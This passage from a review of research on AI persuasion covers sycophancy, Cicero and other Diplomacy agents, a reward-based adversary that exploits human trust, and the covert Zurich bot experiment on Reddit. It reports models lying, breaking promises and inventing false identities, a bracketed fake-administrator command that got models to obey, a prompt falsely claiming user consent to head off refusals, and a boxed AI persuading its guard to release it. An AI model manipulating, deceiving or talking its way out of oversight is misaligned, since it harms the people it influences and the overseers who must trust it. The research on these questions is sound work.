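Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish deferring to claims in a prompt from giving in when a user merely objects. Every purely pretrained model they tested already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their own answers when a user objected, but post-training made them give in more often. Huang and Cai found models giving in to objections earlier in training. The results may differ because the studies used different questions, and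 because Huang and Cai supplied the answer attributed to the model, while Yao and colleagues used the model's own.

Human preferences also favour agreement less than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. In one of them, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with no difference in the rest. The gap was smaller in the other two, and much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Showing a model a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

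These findings fit Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which training on approval depends on a habit the model already has. They also give some support to the idea that models learn social skills from human text, where people often defer to experts and go along with their friends. They don't rule out user feedback as a cause, because none of these studies trained a model on thumbs-up ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did.

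### Flattery and changed minds

A sycophantic model that agrees with everything a person believes may entrench those beliefs, but it won't lead the person to new ones. Flattery could still help a model persuade people if they are less skeptical of someone who praises them.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, looked for such an effect in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain one position, told it to maintain the opposite one, or gave it no instruction about a position. They never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

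| What GPT-4o was to maintain | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |
| No position | −0.37 | 98.2% |

GPT-4o moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, even when it was given no position to defend. This is direct evidence that it influenced people without being told to persuade them. The shift probably happened because the model picked up a leaning in training, though people may also have felt some pressure to give the more socially acceptable answer.

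Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o had reinforced the person's opinion or softened its disagreement until it no longer posed a challenge. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but people in sycophantic conversations felt better and rated the model as closer to their own views and more persuasive.

This is weak evidence against the idea that flattery is a main source of AI persuasion. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it. The estimated effect on opinion was −0.05 points, with a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to +0.4, so the true effect could be as large as that of arguing that feminism had gone too far. A better test would have the same model make the same arguments with and without praise.

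Frantzi and colleagues also measured opinions only once, right after a single conversation. If flattery works mainly by making people trust a model and come back to it, the effect would appear over weeks of use.

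## Influence without language: Diplomacy programs, recommenders and a trained adversary

Every system in the cases so far influenced people with words. Agents that act only through moves, choices or rankings offer a way to test whether the words were necessary. Most of what these agents do to people is not persuasion in the strict sense, because they tell people nothing. But a series of well-chosen rewards could still lead a guard to open the box, so it makes sense to compare how far each kind of system can change what people do.

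### Diplomacy without talk

Researchers have built strong programs for the board game Diplomacy both with and without talk between players, which allows an unusually close comparison. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, where their promises are not binding, and then all submit their orders at the same time. They need allies because a unit can support another player's attack, and a supported attack beats a lone defender.

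In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk, but they can still influence one another through their moves. If England supports a French attack, or leaves the English Channel empty, France learns something about England's plans and may return the favour. If France attacks anyway, England can retaliate and make a second attack less attractive.

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games and then let it practise against itself. The network beat popular older programs that followed hand-written rules. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), it was still an open question how a program might learn to signal its intentions through moves.

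A later program, DORA, learned without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain that in a two-player contest, practice against oneself can lead to a strategy that holds up against any opponent. But cooperation depends on shared conventions, and a program that practises alone may settle on conventions that no human uses.

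Their own program, Diplodocus, looks for good moves but pays a penalty for straying from human habits. In its simplest form, the method gives each move the following probability:

probability ∝ human probability × e^(value ÷ λ)

The value is the program's estimate of how much the move will help, and λ sets how closely the program follows human play. This is the formula for RLHF from the previous section, with 1/λ in place of β. Suppose that people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10%, and that attacking is worth 1 unit more. The formula gives a 23% chance of an attack with λ = 1, and 86% with λ = 0.25. Diplodocus models the other players as having a range of λ values and itself plays with a low one, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from them and plays closer to the best reply.

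Bakhtin, Wu and their colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, one version played against six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Diplodocus could not have done this well if people had refused to cooperate with it, but the tournament did not measure how often its moves changed their plans. The program had a human model, learned from records of people's moves. The proposal to build AI without human models would therefore have to exclude records of human choices as well as human writing.

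### Cicero: a planner with a language model

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a planning engine similar to Diplodocus with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The language model had learned from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages that people had sent one another in 40,408 online games. During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats four steps:

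1. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses a move for Cicero.
2. It considers which moves the player Cicero is writing to might plausibly make, and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes a message that fits both moves. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria and a neighbour could help, the message might ask that neighbour for support.
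4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

The language model could write like a player, but it depended on the planner to determine which requests were worth making. Experts rated its messages for 126 game situations. They judged 21% of them notably good when the model's input was only the conversation, and 37% when the input also included the board and the planned moves.

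Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league. One player said after a game that they suspected an account was a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as an AI.

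It did this while being largely honest, because its messages were based on the moves it intended to make at the time. But we can't tell from the score alone whether the messages persuaded anyone, since Diplodocus also beat most of its human opponents without sending any messages.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its communication. They ran 24 games in which two to four of the players were people and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

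To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and also recorded Cicero's plans. A suggestion counted as successful if the player who received it had not planned to make the suggested move but then made it.

| Who made the suggestion | Who received it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
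| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Both tried to persuade in around 8% of their messages, but Cicero sent far more messages. At these rates, Cicero would have changed roughly 60 human moves over the 24 games, while people changed about 40 of one another's moves.

Distrust may explain part of Cicero's low success rate. These players knew they faced a program and became fairly good at spotting it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet the researchers' software found that Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did, though it made many mistakes in identifying broken commitments. It was more reliable at identifying persuasion. A program that could pass as human, as Cicero did in the 2022 league, might have persuaded more people.

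Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either ordinary language, only the parts about moves, or random lines from old games. The most useful kind of message gave a player 0.2 more supply centres than random lines did, with an uncertainty range from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

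This supports the paper's conclusion that Cicero wins mainly by strategy. The test is slightly biased against finding an effect of language, though, because the table shows that Cicero is hard to persuade. A better experiment would let a silent Cicero and a talking Cicero play against people who could talk among themselves.

### General language models at the board

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but more recent language models can play without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) turned the board into text and had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better.

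Two of the strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, also played without messages. In those games o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers guess that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. Talking gave o3 no obvious advantage, though the researchers did not test whether the two gaps really differed.

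In another test, every power considered Turkey an enemy, and a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command, written in brackets, told the other models to obey and call Turkey their liege. It succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and shifted relations more than twice as far. All the targets were copies of one small model, so these results are little evidence of how people would respond, and people would be unlikely to obey such a command.

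The models also broke many of their promises, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. Some of this may have been incompetence, since the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports on 54 matches of a different strategy game, in which 15 models sent many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them, and only ultimatums led to a victory.

These games show that models can negotiate in a complicated setting without special training. No people took part, so the games don't measure how well the models would persuade human players.

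### An adversary that speaks through rewards

Influence without words also occurs outside board games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. The programs sent no messages and were not trained on any text.

The researchers started with records of people doing a task without an adversary and trained a small neural network, a human model for that one task, to predict each person's next choice. Training directly on people would have been too slow, so they trained a second program, the adversary, by trial and error against the network, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. They then used the adversary on new people.

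In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and a smiley face meant that they had won a cent. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not make one square pay better. It learned to place rewards on the target square when a person was likely to choose that square, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People therefore missed most of the rewards on the other square and never learned how good it was.

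The 157 people who faced this adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary relied on information about how people learn. One trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data got the researchers' simulated person to choose the target only 58% of the time.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. An adversary that controlled only the order of the shapes raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. It had no access to any individual's responses, so the whole effect came from what it had learned about when people in general tend to make mistakes.

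The third task comes closest to a confidence trick. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and decided how many to invest with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to send back. One adversary played the partner and was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously early on, cut repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another adversary, whose goal was equal earnings, used the same knowledge of people to make the outcome fairer.

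The trained adversary shows that manipulation doesn't require language. It gained people's trust and exploited it, and the only information it gave them was how much money they were getting back. But the result applies to small, artificial tasks with stakes of a few cents, where the adversary controlled almost everything that mattered to the decision. Each task also needed its own recordings of people and its own training. An adversary trained to make people prefer the left-hand square has no way to change their opinion of a policy such as a carbon tax.

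### Recommenders that change what people want

Recommenders, the "feeders" on Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools, reach many more people than an adversary in a laboratory. A company may reward its recommender for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. The recommender can increase engagement by finding things users already like, or by changing their tastes to favor things that are easier to supply.

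A simple calculation shows when the second strategy pays. Suppose that a user clicks on 60% of cookery videos and 50% of videos that provoke outrage. The taste for cookery stays the same, but each outrage video makes the user 1 percentage point more likely to click on the next one, up to a maximum of 90%. Over 100 videos, the two policies produce these totals:

cookery only: 100 × 0.6 = 60 clicks

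outrage only: (0.50 + 0.51 + … + 0.89) + 60 × 0.9 ≈ 82 clicks

A recommender trained only to maximize the chance of the next click shows this user cookery, because 60% is more than 50%. Over any run of more than 21 videos, outrage gets more clicks in total, so a recommender trained on total clicks over 100 videos does better with outrage. It can learn this by trying both policies on many users and comparing the clicks, without understanding what outrage is or having any concept of a preference.

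The result depends on the assumption that watching such videos gives people a taste for them. If watching them put people off, the same training would teach the recommender to avoid them. The calculation therefore shows how an incentive to change people can arise without anyone intending it, but not how much real platforms change their users.

A recommender is also an imperfect example of influence without language. It may not read or write any words, but the videos it chooses are full of words that other people wrote, often to persuade. It relies on their skill and selects who sees each video and when. It can therefore influence people on many subjects, but only with messages that somebody has already made.

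### Creating beliefs by arranging events

A system that has learned from language may also influence people without using language. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models could give others particular beliefs by acting instead of talking.

The models received goals such as making one character believe that an object was in the kitchen when it was somewhere else. They could move objects, change them, and send characters in and out of rooms. To do this, a model might let the character see the object in the kitchen, send the character away and then move the object. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

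Slater and colleagues compared six models with 40 people on 600 tasks. For the models, they also turned each task into a written story with questions about what the characters believed. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the results were as follows:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
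| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the human participants, who did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the models could describe a false belief far more reliably than they could create one. Apollo Research had found a similar weakness in GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did not have this gap.

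The characters in these tasks were simulated and always went where the model sent them, whereas a real colleague might ask why they were repeatedly being sent out of the kitchen. The study therefore tests planning more than influence over people. It suggests that a language model can use its knowledge of beliefs without a conversation, but that this ability develops later than persuasive writing. GPT-3 could already change readers' answers in 2021, while Claude 3 Haiku, a much newer model, achieved only one of the 440 false-belief goals.

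### What language adds

Agents without language can influence people, so the language-only part of the claim is false if it means that influence requires language. It is more defensible to say that language removes several limits on an agent's influence.

Dezfouli and colleagues needed separate data on people for each task before they could train their adversaries. They used an earlier study's published records of 484 people choosing between squares, and collected their own data from 770 people pressing a key and 232 investing money. A recommender also has to learn by trying things out on its users. A language model has already learned a good deal about how people react from pretraining, and can use this on someone it has never interacted with. This advantage should not be overstated, because Cicero had also learned from internet text and was still less persuasive than its human opponents.

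Language also lets a system address almost any subject. The models in the UK study argued about 707 political issues without separate training for each one. The adversary could affect only the task it controlled. Diplodocus could make an alliance with France more attractive, but it could not discuss anything outside the game.

A third advantage of language is that it can be used to ask for a specific action. GPT-4 could ask a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA, a request that would be very hard to convey with smiley faces. Specific requests seem to matter in Diplomacy too. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4,000 games between people. Of eight negotiating tactics, discussing particular moves correlated most strongly with gaining supply centres (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Players in a strong position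 may have more moves to discuss, so this doesn't prove that the discussion helped.

The drawback of a message is that it shows people somebody wants something from them. Cicero's opponents suspected it of lying more often than they suspected one another, even though it kept its word better. In the trained-adversary experiment, people who kept choosing the left-hand square had received no message that could make them suspicious.

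For a boxed AI, the ability to make requests probably matters most. An AI that could only submit engineering designs might learn which ones its guard approves and exploit that knowledge. But it could escape this way only if approving one of its designs happened to release it, whereas a language model could ask to be released.

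## The covert experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing how well language models could persuade people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/changemyview, a forum with almost 4 million members on the discussion website Reddit. In most persuasion experiments, participants know they are being studied and get paid to read or listen.

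A user of the forum posts an opinion with reasons for it, and anyone who replies directly to the post has to challenge at least one aspect of the opinion. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta", named after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics.

Deltas are a natural measure of persuasion because the person who held the opinion decides whether it has changed and isn't paid to say so. But a delta may record only a small change. In one exchange the researchers reproduced, a user argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, then gave a delta to a comment for raising factors the user had ignored. The user may still have held the opinion. People also post on r/changemyview because they want to hear the other side, which makes them an unusually receptive audience.

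### How the bots wrote their comments

The researchers described the experiment in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew. By March 2025 their bots had commented on 1,061 posts, and The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers had tried to run 34 accounts, but 21 were soon shadow-banned, so other users could not see what they wrote. The other 13 wrote about 10 to 15 comments a day, in a forum that averages 7,000.

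Each comment went through the same steps:

1. A model discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the persuading models might not have.
2. The researchers assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the community-style condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had won deltas.
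4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

The researchers used a separate model to infer the personal details from the poster's last 100 posts and comments, using clues such as regional slang, mentions of local sports teams and references to college life. The prompt, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and said the model need not worry about privacy. The researchers presumably wrote this to keep the model from refusing.

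The bots also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Since a researcher reviewed every comment, the team must have seen these identities and allowed them.

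The false identities were deception, however good the arguments were. It is less clear that the models invented them on their own, as GPT-4 invented its excuse about poor eyesight. The draft doesn't mention the false identities or whether the prompts encouraged them.

### Deltas and percentiles

The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478.

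| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% range | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Model, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Model, community-style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

To calculate the percentiles, the researchers worked out a delta rate for each user who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They classed as experts those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised bots had a higher rate than 98.2% of the experts.

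If the three conditions were about the same size, these rates correspond to roughly 29, 27 and 14 deltas. The personalised bots received about two more than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The UK study also found that personal data adds little, but the Reddit experiment was so small that it could have missed a modest benefit.

The community-style result is more surprising, because imitating successful comments seems to have halved the success rate. The drop may instead be due to the choice of model, since GPT-4o alone wrote these replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model also contributed to the other two conditions. Still, imitating successful conversations barely helped in the UK study either. In both experiments, models without this imitation training were already persuasive.

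### Problems with the baseline

The 2.7% baseline is how often a person's direct reply to a post won a delta, either immediately or later in the discussion it started. The researchers excluded other comments because those may simply agree with the poster. That was sensible, but the bots and the human commenters still differed in several ways.

The deleted posts are the biggest concern, since more than half of the sample disappeared. Posters who lose interest probably award few deltas, and they may also be more likely to delete their posts. Leaving those posts out would then make the bots look better. The draft doesn't say whether the human baseline left them out too. In the worst case, none of the deleted posts produced a delta, and the personalised rate falls to

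0.180 × 478 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 8%

If deletions were spread evenly, the generic rate also falls to about 8% and the community-style rate to about 4%. All three rates are still above 2.7%, so the deletions could account for more than half of the bots' lead, but not all of it.

The bots were also never given posts about recent news, and it is unclear whether the baseline excludes such posts. They replied quickly, whereas a person who replies hours later may find that the poster has left or has already given someone else a delta for the same argument. The researchers report that their results held after adjusting for timing, but the draft gives no figures for this.

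Other bots could also distort the comparison. Nobody knows how many of the "human" comments came from automated accounts, and crude bots would lower the baseline. Some of the original posters may have been bots too.

The comparison with experts partly addresses this, because people who have earned 30 deltas are unlikely to be crude bots or careless commenters. Experts can also choose posts where they expect to do well, and the bots could not. But the bots could invent a new life story for every post, while an honest expert has only one to draw on.

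The draft reports that forum users never raised concerns that the comments came from an AI, and suggests that networks of bots could therefore blend into online communities. But the forum's rules seem to discourage such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that discussing the fake accounts under that announcement would not break Rule 3. Reddit's automated systems may also have detected the accounts better than its users did. A spokesperson said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. That fits with 21 of the 34 accounts having been shadow-banned, though the other 13 were not.

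### OpenAI's test on the same forum

OpenAI had used the forum to test how persuasive its models were without posting there. The *o1 System Card*, first published in September 2024, explains the method. OpenAI collected existing posts along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters then saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

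A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. Suppose that three human replies have average grades of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.8, and two model replies have 3.0 and 4.0. The first model reply beats two of the human replies and the second beats all three, so the model wins 5 of the 6 pairings and scores 83%. OpenAI calls this score a percentile and counts anything above 95 as clearly superhuman.

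| Model | September 2024 | December 2024 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | About 80–90 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 77 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | About 80–90 |
| o1 | | High 80s |
| o3-mini | | About 80–90 |

The later figures come from the December edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* (2025). OpenAI attributes changes between the two editions to a newer GPT-4o and a more finished o1-preview. That wouldn't explain why the score for GPT-3.5, a much older model, dropped 12 points. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-3.5 and its successors is large in both columns.

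In the October 2026 essay *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch compares GPT-4o's score, at about the 78th percentile, with the 98th percentile in the Zurich experiment. Linch takes the gap of more than a standard deviation as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate how persuasive models can be. This may be true, but the two percentiles measure different things.

OpenAI compares single replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the bots' average success with the averages of individual users. A persuader can have a better average than almost everyone and still fail most of the time, as the personalised bots did with 82% of their comments. Treating deltas the way OpenAI treats grades makes this clear. If a bot's comment and a human one are drawn at random, the bot's wins a delta and the human's does not about 17.5% of the time, and neither or both win one about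 80.3% of the time. Counting those ties as half a win gives

0.175 + 0.803 ÷ 2 ≈ 58%

On this scale, the bots that outranked 98% of experts score only 58. A delta is a much coarser measure than a five-point grade, so the 58 shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 78 either.

OpenAI also compared AI with human replies that were already persuasive, whereas the Zurich baseline includes both good and bad replies. The Zurich bots had the advantage of a tournament between 16 drafts, and OpenAI describes no such selection.

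The most important difference is that OpenAI's raters graded arguments against someone else's opinion, so no one in the test had to change their own mind. A rater may admire a well-organised argument that the poster has heard many times, or overlook a remark that answers the poster's real worry. OpenAI's *Deep research* system card, from early 2025, acknowledges that real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, and says that the company was reconsidering its approach. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025.

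### Complaint, apology and withdrawal

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They admitted breaking the rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum on 26 April.

The moderators wrote in their announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) that they would have refused permission if asked. They also wrote that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission again.

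The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university describes something short of approval. In 2024 the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the platform's rules.

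After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the project "yields important insights", that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), however, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in a study have to know about its risks even when these are low.

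Reddit reacted more strongly than the university. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company banned the accounts and removed their comments. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. They later fully apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before an experiment begins.

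The experiment also harmed the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her and has a copy of the draft, which is no longer available at the researchers' own link.

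### Whether deception made the evidence better

The researchers defended the secrecy on scientific grounds, arguing that people who have consented to an experiment know someone may try to persuade them, while a real manipulator's targets do not. Linch agrees that the study's unfairness makes it more realistic, because harmful persuasion will also be unfair. Linch is most struck by how easily the models lied.

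The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new, since OpenAI had done similar research with a downloaded copy of the forum. They were mistaken about the evidence, because the Zurich experiment, unlike OpenAI's test, could show that someone had reconsidered an opinion. But their ethical objection doesn't depend on this claim, as they held that even a well-designed study of this kind would be wrong.

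The secrecy made the experiment realistic only in that its targets did not know a machine was addressing them. They had asked strangers to change their minds, unlike someone who comes across propaganda while looking for football scores. Deltas also don't show whether a change of mind lasted, and one discussion can't show the effect of repeated contact. A later eight-week experiment on covert persuasion examined that effect.

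Because the researchers withdrew the study, nobody can settle the questions that the draft leaves open. The draft is only a summary, written while the experiment was still running, and it doesn't include the analyses behind its claim that the results are robust. It is good evidence that models in 2024 could persuade some people who didn't know they were reading AI-written text, but much weaker evidence that the models were six times as persuasive as people.

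The draft doesn't separate the results for comments that used a false identity from the results for those that didn't. This omission matters most for the question of manipulation, because it leaves unclear whether the bots persuaded people mainly by lying about who they were, which people can do too, or whether comments without a false identity did just as well, which would show skill at argument.

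Researchers could test the effect of the lies in an experiment with consent. Volunteers would join a discussion forum knowing that some members might be AI systems and that some might lie, but not which ones. Researchers would randomly allow some models to invent personal histories and forbid others, then tell everyone the truth at the end. The volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the effects might be smaller, but comparing the two groups of models would still show how much the lies added to their persuasiveness.

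## AI against human debaters and canvassers

The Zurich researchers compared their bots with people who had answered other posts, at other times and for their own reasons. A fairer test assigns people at random to an AI or a human persuader and holds both persuaders to the same rules. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run between December 2023 and April 2024. Each of the 900 participants, Americans recruited through Prolific, had one short written debate with either GPT-4 or another participant.

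### Ten minutes against GPT-4

The debates covered 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people argued for a position they didn't hold. Each side had four minutes to make its case, three to answer the other's and three to conclude. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

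The researchers then estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opposing side. The comparison group debated a person who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

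Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase is smaller than it sounds. Suppose that 30% of the comparison group ended above some level of agreement. Their odds were 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43. Raising these by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The paper also turns the result into a win rate for GPT-4 with personal data:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

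This leaves out every comparison in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Participants tended to move towards the side they had just argued for in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data. They may have persuaded themselves by spending ten minutes defending a position, such as support for school uniforms. The results are therefore better evidence of how GPT-4 compared with human opponents than of how far either could move a listener.

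The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* after discovering a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a range of −2.9% to +127.6%, which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one. A very large benefit is unlikely because the UK study of 19 models, which was far bigger, found that personal data added little.

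GPT-4 also did this while writing less than its opponents, because the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences per stage. It relied on logic and facts, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common. Its style was easy to recognise, and about three in four opponents correctly identified it as an AI. However, the human debaters were modest competition, since they were ordinary Prolific workers paid about 3 dollars to finish a debate whether or not they convinced anyone.

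### Seven studies and no overall difference

Without personal data, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a person, a typical result at the time. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments up to May 2025 that compared language models directly with people. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The seven studies include the debates with GPT-4, the survey on GPT-3's propaganda and the experiments on smoking and assault weapons.

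On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, though the true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to +0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point in the models' favour, and the range is from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 points in the models' favour.

The results behind the average varied a lot. About three quarters of that variation was more than chance would produce, so the models probably did better in some settings than in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible reasons: which language model was used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and what the subject was. None of these made a significant difference by itself. Combined in one statistical model, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and the language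 models did almost half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages.

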